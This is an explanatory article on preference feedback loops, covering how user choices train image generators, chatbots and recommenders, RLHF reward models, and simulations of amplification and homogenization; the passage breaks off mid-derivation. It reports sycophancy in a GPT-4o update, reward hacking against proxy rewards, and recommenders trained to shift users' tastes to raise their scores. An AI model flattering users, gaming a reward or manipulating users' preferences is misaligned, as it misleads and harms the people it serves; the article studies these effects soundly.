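# Preference feedback loops: what happens when users' choices among model outputs are used to train the next model

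## How a user's choice becomes training data

A preference feedback loop is a cycle in which users choose among a system's outputs, developers train the system on those choices, and the retrained system produces the next outputs users choose from. Recommender systems, which pick videos, songs or products from a catalogue, have used such loops for years, and chatbots and image generators have done so more recently. A thumbs-up, a request for another answer or a click on one of four pictures leaves a record that developers can use to train the next model. Users know what they like better than any developer does, and they provide this evidence for free. But they can only react to what the system showed them, so after a round or two of retraining, the system is partly learning from its own earlier behaviour.

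### One picture out of four

Midjourney makes an image generator that people can use through a public channel on the chat platform Discord. A user types a prompt, and a bot posts four images in a grid. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom". The user chooses the butterfly they like and asks for a larger version, which Midjourney calls "upscaling". Only upscaled images go into the JourneyDB dataset.

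Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) built that dataset for *JourneyDB* by crawling the channel's public chat history. They kept images made from text alone, removed Midjourney's own settings from the prompts, and ended up with 4,692,751 images, 4,453,193 of them in the training set. The collection has only about 1.73 million distinct prompts, or an average of 2.7 images per prompt. People must often have kept several pictures from a grid or run the same prompt again, so one winner per grid is a simplification.

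Sun and colleagues wanted to test how well models understand generated images, but their dataset is also used to train image generators. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025), a survey, lists it among the datasets for training text-to-image models, and *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025), which presents a method for fine-tuning image generators, includes it in its training and evaluation data. So a user who only wanted a bigger butterfly also has a small influence on what later models draw. This is curation, in which some outputs are selected over others and kept as training data.

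The JourneyDB loop is loose because the choices of Midjourney's users feed other developers' models. Midjourney also collects choices for its own models. Before releasing version 8 of its generator, it asked users in *V8 Rating Party!* to pick the more beautiful of two images so that its system could learn what the community wanted. Some of the images were deliberately plain or even bad. Midjourney repeated the exercise at full resolution for versions 8.1 and 8.2 in *High-res rating*. The meaning of a click can also change between versions. According to Midjourney's *Upscalers*, the four buttons under a Discord grid enlarged an image before version 5, but since then they have only separated it from the other three.

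### The steps of the loop

Without the butterfly, the cycle looks like this:

1. Generate or rank. A generator makes candidate outputs; a recommender scores the items in its catalogue and sorts them.
2. Show. The interface presents a few of them: four images, one chatbot answer, the top ten videos.
3. Choose. The user clicks, keeps, rates, ignores or leaves.
4. Record. The system logs the reaction, ideally together with everything it had shown.
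5. Retrain. Engineers, or an automatic process, update the model on the log.
6. Redeploy. The new version goes live and supplies the candidates for step 1.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender whose users take an item from the recommended list with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise choose independently. At η = 0, the recommendations don't affect the training data, so there is no feedback loop. As η rises, more of the next training set consists of items the system itself recommended.

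### Recommenders and generators

A recommender reorders items that already exist, so a determined listener can still search the catalogue for a song it ranks low. A generator makes the items itself. If retraining has made it stop drawing a certain kind of picture, users have no catalogue to search and can only try to describe the picture well enough in a prompt.

Recommenders also learn from users' choices much faster. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was already using in production. Clicks and likes enter a queue. A program matches each action to the features of the request that prompted it, a training worker updates the model on the result, and the system sends changed parameters to the live service every few minutes. Some reactions arrive late (a shopper may take days to buy something), so the system must store the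 original request and wait. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one ByteDance system, more than 10% of the parameters representing users and items change within ten minutes. It also cites industry evidence that delaying updates by more than five minutes can measurably reduce engagement.

Developers of generative models usually go weeks or months between updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in about a year. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month.

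Some generators are updated much more often, which suggests that the slow pace is more a habit of the industry than a property of generators. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) reports that releasing a version and collecting the reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and says that most other providers release a new model only every few months. For Cursor's coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new versions as often as every five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Generators and recommenders have also begun to merge. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, whose service has more than 400 million daily users. In this system, a generative model and a model of user engagement both train on the same stream of reactions.

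### What each signal leaves out

A user signal is any recorded behaviour that a developer treats as evidence of preference. Users give explicit signals on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-down or a vote between two pictures. Implicit signals are by-products of other actions. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that shoppers and streaming users do not always leave ratings, while platforms log every purchase and play, so most of the data is implicit.

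| User signal | Type | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or "love" reaction | Explicit | Everyone who did not react; whether the answer was true |
| Thumbs-down | Explicit | Which part of the answer failed |
| Vote between two outputs | Explicit | How big the difference was; whether either output was any good |
| Click, play or purchase | Implicit | Later regret |
| Enlarging or saving one image | Implicit | Why the user passed over the others |
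| Regenerating or rephrasing | Implicit | Whether the answer was bad, the request was vague or the user was curious |
| Continuing the conversation | Implicit | Whether the conversation did the user any good |
| Accepting suggested code | Implicit | Bugs that surface next week |

Continuation is easy to record, but it doesn't show why the user kept talking. Nie and colleagues counted a user as continuing if a reply came within ten minutes, reasoning that people reply to what engages them, which is probably true most of the time. But *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran on average more than twice as long. The finding is a correlation, from the logs of people who in some cases exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Still,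 no one could distinguish such a conversation from a pleasant evening's chat using a log that records only that the user continued. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five, kept two (continuation and thumbs-up) for selecting training examples, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators.

Users' follow-up messages carry more information but are harder to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 real conversations by hand, sorting follow-ups into praise, rephrased requests, complaints with or without a correction, and requests for clarification. Praise was rare and complaints were common, especially late in a conversation. In a larger, automatically labelled sample, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Looking at these cases, the researchers found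 users praising the model for answering requests it arguably should have refused and, in one of the two datasets, using praise to coax it into harmful tasks. A developer who treats every praised answer as a good training example will include these answers too.

In every row of the table, users can choose only among the items the system showed them, which leads to an error called exposure bias. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) notes that a missing interaction does not always mean dislike. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, states that an item a user never saw is certain to have no recorded interaction from that user, or P(S = 0 | E = 0) = 1, where E is exposure and S is a recorded interaction. The error compounds in a feedback loop because the previous version of the recommender determined who saw what. If the next version treats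 a missing interaction as dislike, it ranks the item even lower, and fewer users get the chance to choose it.

### From choices to a reward

To learn from choices, a developer needs some account of how people make them. The usual one supposes that every output has a hidden number attached, its reward, which stands for how much users like it. People are not perfectly consistent, so the output with the higher reward wins more often without winning every time. The Bradley-Terry rule makes this exact for two outputs, y₁ and y₂, with rewards r(y₁) and r(y₂):

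$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The Luce rule extends the same idea to K outputs, such as the four images in a Midjourney grid:

$$P(\text{choose } y_k) = \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + \dots + e^{r(y_K)}}$$

If one image leads three equal rivals by 1, users pick it 47.5% of the time and each rival 17.5%.

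Under this rule, choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the choices. A user shown four bad butterfly images will still enlarge one, and the log will look the same as if all four were good. The rule also ignores where an item sits on the screen, although eye-tracking studies cited in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* show that people mostly examine the top of a list. The simplest version uses a single reward for everyone, so it doesn't distinguish between users with opposite tastes.

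Nobody can observe the reward directly, so developers estimate it. A reward model is a model trained to predict which outputs people will favour, and its score then helps to train another model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common recipe: take a language model, add a small component that outputs a single number, and show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training minimises

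$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry rule turned into a penalty. It is small when the model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round. After training, the reward model can score answers that no user has ever seen. That is why it is useful, and also why it can go wrong without anyone noticing.

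Lambert divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI describes much the same process for ChatGPT, with several weighted reward signals. An April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

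A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer or user really wants. Push hard enough on a proxy and the language model finds features that raise the score without improving the answer, which researchers call reward hacking. The standard defence is a penalty for moving far from the starting model, as in the objective that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out:

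$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and the KL divergence D_KL measures how far the first has moved from the second. The number β sets the price of moving. In theory the best solution has a simple form, which Ferbach and colleagues also use:

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

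If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time, and that answer's reward is 2 higher than every other answer's, its share rises to about 7% at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.25. The users' preferences are the same in all three cases, so the developer's choice of β determines how common the answer becomes.

A feedback loop can also work without a reward model. Cursor turns accepted and rejected suggestions directly into rewards. Developers using JourneyDB train on the outputs users kept, and Ferbach and colleagues proved that doing this repeatedly has much the same effect as optimising a reward.

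### Amplification, distortion and drift

Suppose an image service produces far more glossy, saturated pictures after a year of such a loop, and users keep choosing them. At least three things could have happened, and people often fail to distinguish them.

Amplification is the growth of a small initial preference into a much larger share of the output over repeated rounds of training. For example, if users pick the glossier of two images 55 times in 100, a generator retrained each round on only the chosen images eventually produces almost nothing but glossy ones. This can happen even if users' tastes stay the same and no one chooses badly.

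Distortion is a gap between what the recorded signal rewards and what users value on reflection. For example, a user gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praised their business plan, and six months later wishes it had pointed out the missing expenses in the budget. Distortion can occur in a single round, though a feedback loop will then amplify whatever the faulty signal rewards.

Preference drift is a change in users' preferences caused by what the system shows them. For example, a listener who never cared for country music hears it in recommended playlists all winter and starts looking for it unprompted in spring. This change is not necessarily harmful, since people also acquire good tastes this way.

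Amplification, distortion and drift look much the same in a click log. To find amplification, a researcher has to compare what the system produces with what users preferred at the start. To find distortion, the researcher has to compare users' clicks with a second, more considered judgement from the same users. Drift is the hardest to establish, because the researcher needs a measure of users' taste from outside the system, taken before and after they use it, and preferably a comparison group that never used it.

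### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can use mathematical models and simulations to run a loop for hundreds of rounds and see what follows if users choose by, say, the Luce rule, but not to establish that real users choose that way. If preference drift is written into a simulation's code, the simulation will produce it, so the result is not evidence that drift happens in practice. Researchers can test causes with controlled experiments, either by showing two groups different outputs and comparing what they choose, or by training two models on different choices and comparing what they learn. These experiments are usually short and take place in artificial settings.

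Companies can also run A/B tests, which randomly assign users of a live product to different versions. These give good evidence of how a new version changes users' behaviour. But the tests at Meta that Nie and colleagues report lasted seven days each and measured engagement, so a distorted signal could be mistaken for success. They also compare one version with the one before it, which tests a single cycle of the feedback loop, while the concern is mostly about many cycles.

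The GPT-4o update is a documented failure in a widely used product. It proves that this kind of failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it does, and the account of its causes comes from the company that made the mistake. Field studies of recommenders involve real people on real platforms, but they are usually short and run on the platform's terms, and outside researchers rarely control the retraining. Trials of corrections can show that a fix changed a particular measure on a particular system, but a fix that works in a simulation or on old logs may still fail once users react to it.

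## Mathematical models and simulations of recommender loops

Models of recommender loops differ on whether a user's taste can change. In some, each recommendation shifts taste slightly, so preferences can drift. Others hold taste fixed and track how retraining alone affects people's choices. Consumption can narrow in both kinds, but in several models this result depends mostly on how the researchers describe the user.

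### Interest that feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item *a* at step *t* as a number, μ_t(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. At each step the recommender shows a few items and the user clicks on some of them. The recommender then updates its estimate of the user, but the user's interest may move as well. Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They define a weak and a strong version, each of which must hold with probability 1:

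$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|=\infty \;\;\text{(weak)} \qquad\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|=\infty \;\;\text{(strong)}$$

In the weak version, interest can return from an extreme as long as it later becomes more extreme, while in the strong version it moves away permanently.

People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" for the same thing. Jiang and colleagues reserve "echo chamber" for the user's side, where repeated exposure to an item strengthens the user's liking or dislike of it. A filter bubble is on the system's side and means only that the recommender shows a limited selection. To study the echo chamber by itself, they take away the recommender's choice and show the user the same item forever. Interest then follows

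$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+f(\mu_t,\xi_t)$$

where ξ is random noise and f is the user's reaction to one more exposure.

Weak degeneracy requires only a threshold above which a user's interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. A user whose interest takes random steps up and down, with no reinforcement, meets this condition. So does a user whose interest keeps returning toward its starting point, provided the noise is unbounded. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of an echo chamber.

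Strong degeneracy requires further conditions. No single change in interest may exceed some fixed size. Once interest is high enough, it must rise by at least some fixed amount per step on average, and once it is low enough, it must fall by at least some fixed amount per step on average. Strong likes and dislikes must therefore tend to grow stronger. The theorem does not establish whether real people's interests change this way.

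The simplest case has no noise:

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b$$

With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, 50 exposures raise interest to about 117 if k is 0.1 and shrink it to about 0.005 if k is −0.1. For any k between −2 and 0, the user's interest settles at a stable level however often the recommender shows the item. If k is above 0, a recommender that keeps showing the item can only affect how fast interest grows.

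Jiang and colleagues then add the recommender back in a simulation with one user and 100 items. The recommender shows five items at a time for 5,000 steps, and the user is more likely to click on items that interest them more. A click changes interest in an item by δ and a non-click changes it by −δ, where each item has its own fixed δ, chosen at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Interest must run to an extreme only for items with a positive δ, although the researchers state that it must do so for every item. For the other half or so, a click lowers interest and a non-click raises it, so interest hovers around zero.

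Two standard learning algorithms, neither of which had access to δ, soon showed almost nothing except the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. Those items earned more clicks the more often they appeared, so an algorithm that optimized only for clicks came to select them. A recommender given the user's exact current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than either algorithm, and random recommendations did so most slowly. Adding a little noise to this recommender sped up the process, because it happened to show items with stronger reinforcement than those it first recommended most. Continued exploration and a steadily growing catalogue slowed the process. Results on real film ratings from the MovieLens site were inconclusive and depended on the measure of interest.

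In this simulation, a click on one item carries no information about any other, whereas most real recommenders use clicks on some items to predict interest in others. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* and model a recommender that uses matrix factorization, which represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Multiplying the user's list u by the item's list x gives a score, s = u·x, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s). It recommends high-scoring items more often, observes the user's reaction and adjusts u to reduce its prediction error.

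The result depends on what the researchers assume about the user. They set the true probability of liking an item to

$$\pi(x)=\sigma(s)+\gamma\,\alpha\,r(s),\qquad r(s)=K s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity, α keeps the total between 0 and 1, and K is a constant of about 2.33. The user likes a positively scored item more often than the system predicts, and a negatively scored item less often. The gap almost disappears at extreme scores, where the researchers assume that the user already has a firm opinion. The shift can be large at γ = 0.5, the value used in most of their graphs, although they describe it as slight. For an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like it, but the true chance is 79%.

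If λ is the learning rate and f(x) is the probability of recommending item x, the system's average update is

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\lambda\sum_x f_t(x)\,\gamma\,\alpha\,r(s_x)\,x$$

The system raises its prediction to match the user, the user moves beyond the new prediction, and the system raises it again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user's preference vector, u, gets longer in every round, provided the items vary along every dimension of the model. It stays the same only at u = 0, when the user has no preferences, and even the smallest preference starts the growth. In simulations with artificial items, film ratings and song ratings, the items split into those the user was almost certain to like and those the user was almost certain not to like.

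If γ, the assumed drift, is set to zero, the average update is also zero, so the drift produces the entire result. The drift is also odd because the formula defines the user's taste relative to the system's prediction. If the recommender wrongly predicts that someone enjoys horror films, the simulated user will enjoy them even more than predicted.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each group. Videos with borderline nudity had made up, on average, more than a quarter of what these users saw over a week. For the treated group, Facebook cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their original value. The treated users saw fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. They had probably been getting more of this material than they wanted. But the experiment didn't measure whether the recommender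 had changed their taste, so the assumption behind the theorem remains untested.

Neither model allows for boredom. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, and notes that this creates a negative feedback loop in which exposure reduces interest. In the linear model above, such a user has a negative k. The same person could plausibly have a positive k for political news and a negative one for pasta recipes, so a single answer to whether recommenders create echo chambers would be wrong for one of those topics.

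### When changing users pays

In these models, the recommender changes its users as a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ask when training could reward a recommender for doing this. Suppose developers score a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can improve because it gets better at predicting, as they intend, or because its users become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave. The score does not show which of these caused the improvement.

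Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training. The incentive to change users normally stays hidden when a recommender is trained only on the immediate click, because the benefit comes later, in someone else's click or the same person's next visit. An algorithm that adds up rewards over a long period can directly learn to change users.

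The less obvious route is a second layer of selection on top of ordinary training. In population-based training, developers run many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Even if each learner trains only on immediate results, one that happens to make its users more predictable scores higher, so it gets copied.

One experiment tests this in a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it stands for giving up immediate reward to change future conditions. A learner trained only on the current round should always defect, and ordinary learners did. With population-based training, learners often cooperated, especially in large populations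 with frequent copying.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, could fail without a second layer. In 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated, although the researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result. The learner tended to repeat its last move, so a cooperative move usually came right after another one, when the reward was higher because of the earlier move. The algorithm credited that higher reward to the current move.

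Krueger and colleagues then simulate a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When the recommender shows a reader an article at the top, readers of that type become more interested in its topic. Readers who like the top article also become more likely to return. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. The researchers point out that they built the readers' suggestibility into the simulation. They found that changing the training method, while keeping the same performance measure, can make a recommender exploit suggestibility that is already there.

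Developers can keep the incentive hidden by training on immediate reactions or old logs, and by not choosing between recommenders based on their long-run results. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation, where the groups became so different that a recommender suited to one no longer suited another.

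Companies may create a second layer of training without thinking of it as training. A team that tests several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the best figures is also selecting on results, and the longer the test runs, the more a version's figures can benefit from changes it has caused in its users. Hiding the incentive to change users doesn't prevent drift. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the user also drifted under random recommendations, but more slowly.

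### Loops in which tastes stay fixed

Retraining can change what people choose even if nobody's taste changes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulate 100 users with fixed preferences on a platform that adds ten new items every round. Each item has a fixed utility for each user, who can judge about 98% of it in advance. In every round the user takes the item with the highest value of

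$$(\text{known utility})\times(\text{rank})^{-0.8}$$

The second factor represents people's tendency to choose from the top of a list. A user will choose the tenth item over the first only if it is worth more than six times as much to them.

Chaney and colleagues compare six recommenders. One ranks items by popularity, one matches the attributes of items to the user, one uses matrix factorization and one relies on what the user's friends chose. The other two, included for comparison, are a random recommender and an "ideal" one that knows every user's true utilities. In one version of the experiment, the researchers train each system once, after 50 rounds, and observe it for another 50. In the other, they first train it after ten rounds and retrain it in each of the remaining 90.

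The researchers look for homogenization, a fall in variety, between users rather than within one user's consumption. They pair each user with the most similar other user and calculate the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number at least one has consumed. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the researchers subtract the overlap that the same pair would have under the ideal recommender.

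When the systems were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every system except the random one made users more similar than the ideal recommender did, and this excess grew without a matching gain in utility. The users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal recommender were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their partner's. Chaney and colleagues suspect that people with unusual tastes suffer most, because a system that summarises each user in a few numbers represents them badly.

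Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months replicating Chaney and colleagues' study and found that its main result depended on a single line of code. The original study paired users by the recommender's estimates of their similarity, which were updated after every retraining. Winecoff and colleagues had at first misread the paper and paired users by their true, unchanging preferences. With that pairing, matrix factorization and attribute matching made users less similar than the ideal recommender did, which reversed the original conclusion.

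Both definitions are reasonable, but the fixed pairing is better for testing whether two people with the same tastes become too similar. A recommender that learns from choices tends to rate two people as alike because they have chosen the same items, so its own pairing is likely to select pairs with a high overlap. Chaney and colleagues also compared random pairs of users, which don't depend on the recommender's similarity ratings, and again every system except the random one raised similarity above the ideal. The finding that the whole population becomes more alike is therefore better supported than the finding about close neighbours.

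Popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular, can also arise when users' tastes are fixed. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulate this in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, they train a recommender, let every user pick from its recommendations, estimate the rating the user would give, and add it to the data. They try three methods. The first recommends the most popular films the user hasn't seen, the second uses the ratings of similar users, and the third, Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), is a form of matrix factorization that learns to rank chosen films above the rest.

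Average popularity rose with all three methods. It rose most steeply with BPR, which started by recommending a relatively large share of the catalogue and ended with a much smaller one. The researchers explain the rise with a short calculation. Suppose the average popularity of films in the data is P, and recommended films exceed it by θ. If users add K choices to a dataset of size D, the new average is

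$$P_{t+1}\approx P_t+\frac{K\,\theta_t}{D_t+K}$$

As long as θ is positive, popularity rises in every round and the next recommender is trained on more skewed data. This is the simplest form of amplification. The calculation assumes that the recommender favours popular films in every round, without explaining why it would.

Mansoury and colleagues also compared men, who supplied three-quarters of the original ratings, with women. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in women's records moved toward that of the original population as a whole, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's records also ended up further from their starting point than men's did. The researchers make clear that only the system's records changed, not anyone's underlying taste.

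The simulated viewers have no underlying taste, though. They choose only by a film's position in the ranking and are more likely to pick films nearer the top, so a woman who dislikes action films will accept one if the recommender ranks it first. Real viewers sometimes refuse, and each refusal would slow the loop. The simulation shows how far recorded tastes can move if users don't resist, which is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

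### Individual and collective diversity

A recommender can make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items. If ten listeners each play only one artist, and each chooses a different one, their individual diversity is low, but together they support ten artists equally. If a recommender then leads all ten to divide their time among the same five popular artists, each person's listening becomes more varied, but half the original artists may lose their audience. Researchers call this rise in individual diversity alongside a fall in collective diversity the diversity paradox. Winecoff and colleagues note a similar split in a 2020 simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in which recommendations kept individual users' consumption from narrowing but made users more like one another.

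Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found much the same with Amazon purchase histories. They varied the adoption rate η and compared the results after two simulated years. As users relied more on recommendations, each user's purchases became more even, while total demand became more concentrated under most recommenders. At full adoption, the LightGCN algorithm more than doubled the average similarity between users, while NeuMF reduced it by a third.

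In February 2026, most of the same team published *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, which argues that the individual half of the paradox is an illusion. Barlacchi and colleagues used Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 kinds of product, and listening histories from the music service Last.fm for 366 people and 9,254 artists. They compared six recommenders that learn only from past choices (ItemKNN, BPR, NeuMF, NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL) with two that also use information about the users and items (DeepFM and DCN-V2). They simulated 24 months at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, retraining the recommenders at the end of each month. Each simulated person made as many choices per day as the real person had.

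They measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 as one item accounts for almost all of it, so a higher Gini means less diversity. The individual Gini measures how unevenly one person's consumption is spread over the items they have consumed, and the collective Gini measures how unevenly total consumption is spread over all items.

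They compared adoption rates at the end of the two years and found part of the old paradox. On Last.fm, greater adoption spread individual listening much more evenly under all eight recommenders, while collective diversity changed little. On Amazon the individual effect was small, but demand generally became more concentrated. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one SpectralCF example, raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

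Over time, however, the individual Gini rose every month at every adoption rate and in both datasets, so each person's consumption became less even. Users started with more diverse consumption when adoption was greater, but that diversity still declined. Collective concentration also grew, though more and more slowly. Users became more similar to each other on Amazon, while similarity hardly changed on Last.fm, where people share far fewer items to begin with. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop narrows individual consumption, and that comparisons made only at the end of a simulation had hidden this.

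That conclusion is too strong, because the adoption rates include η = 0, at which users never take a recommendation. The recommender can't be narrowing those users' consumption, so the cause must lie in how the simulated users choose for themselves. They pick from a set in which 40% of the items are generally popular, 40% are the user's own most frequent choices and 20% are unfamiliar. Within this set, the more uneven a user's past consumption is, the more strongly popular items attract them, so unevenness can reinforce itself without any recommender. Ordinary accumulation may also contribute, because someone who has bought twenty things once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, which can only rise.

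When η = 1, users choose only from recommended lists, so the narrowing in that case comes from the loop. The simulation therefore supports only the claim that the recommender loop and the habits the researchers gave their simulated users both narrow individual consumption over time. The best way to find out what recommendations add is still to compare people with different adoption rates at the same time. On Last.fm, heavy adopters' listening was more evenly spread.

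Even that advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the individual Gini counts only items a person has already consumed. Someone who plays a single artist all year scores 0, the same as someone who divides the year equally among a hundred, so the score doesn't measure range. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for SpectralCF on Last.fm, where the lower Gini came from people spreading their attention more evenly over artists they already knew rather than discovering new ones. They found more discovery with ItemKNN, which brought new listeners to obscure artists.

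### Repetition, retraining and the simulated user

The main simulations treat their users quite differently:

| Simulation | Can taste change? | Repetition | When the recommender updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, after each item shown | Allowed; no boredom | Every step |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Yes, relative to the system's prediction | Allowed; no boredom | Every step |
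| Krueger and colleagues | Yes, toward whatever appears at the top | Allowed; exposure always raises interest | Every step, plus periodic copying |
| Chaney and colleagues | No | Each item at most once | Once, or every round |
| Mansoury and colleagues | No taste beyond the initial records | Each film at most once | Every round |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Only through popularity and habit | Encouraged; no boredom | Monthly |

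None of these simulated users tires of a kind of item. Chaney and colleagues forbid repeats as a simple way to represent falling enjoyment, but their users can consume ninety nearly identical items in a row without liking the last one any less. They think a more realistic model, in which a varied collection is worth more than a uniform one, would show larger losses from homogenization. Those losses could also be shorter-lived, since bored users would choose items further down the list and the next model would be trained on those choices. Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) instead make repeats more likely, because a product that someone buys often is more likely to be among that person's options next time. This assumption fits products that people buy regularly, such as coffee, better than it fits furniture. They list the desire for novelty among the factors they left out.

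The other large gap is the effect of retraining frequency. Chaney and colleagues, who offer the clearest comparison, found that the excess similarity faded when the system was trained only once but persisted when it was retrained every round. This is good evidence that repeating the loop matters, not just having a recommender. They did not test intermediate schedules. Barlacchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that retraining frequency was a likely influence they had yet to study, and their 2026 simulations retrain monthly throughout.

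Rounds are also hard to convert into calendar time. Mansoury and colleagues say that their 20 rounds represent a sequence of interactions and have no fixed length. The number of choices people make between updates probably affects the loop more than the number of days does. In Chaney and colleagues' repeated case, each user makes one choice before the system retrains. A live recommender that updates every few minutes may be closer to that case than to the monthly simulations, even though those use real purchase and listening histories and look more realistic.

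More realistic simulated users would help, but *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender. It proposes using simulated users to test extreme cases instead. For instance, a developer could run the same recommender with users who never tire of a topic and with users who tire of it after three items. If both groups end up with narrow recommendations, boredom is unlikely to keep real users' recommendations varied. If only the first group does, the developer needs to find out how quickly real people get bored.

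## Mathematical models of generators retrained on chosen outputs

The mathematics of generators in a preference feedback loop starts with the work of Ferbach and colleagues. They describe a generator by the probability that it produces each possible output, and work out how those probabilities change when a developer repeatedly retrains it on the outputs users chose. Most later papers keep their equation and change one assumption.

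### Why chosen outputs multiply

In each round, the model produces K candidates, a user picks one by the Luce rule, and the developer trains the next model on the picks alone. Training is assumed to be perfect, so the next model produces each output as often as it appears among the picks.

Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model produces output x in round t. On average, x appears K·p_t(x) times among the K candidates, and each appearance wins with a probability that depends on its own reward and its rivals' rewards. Therefore

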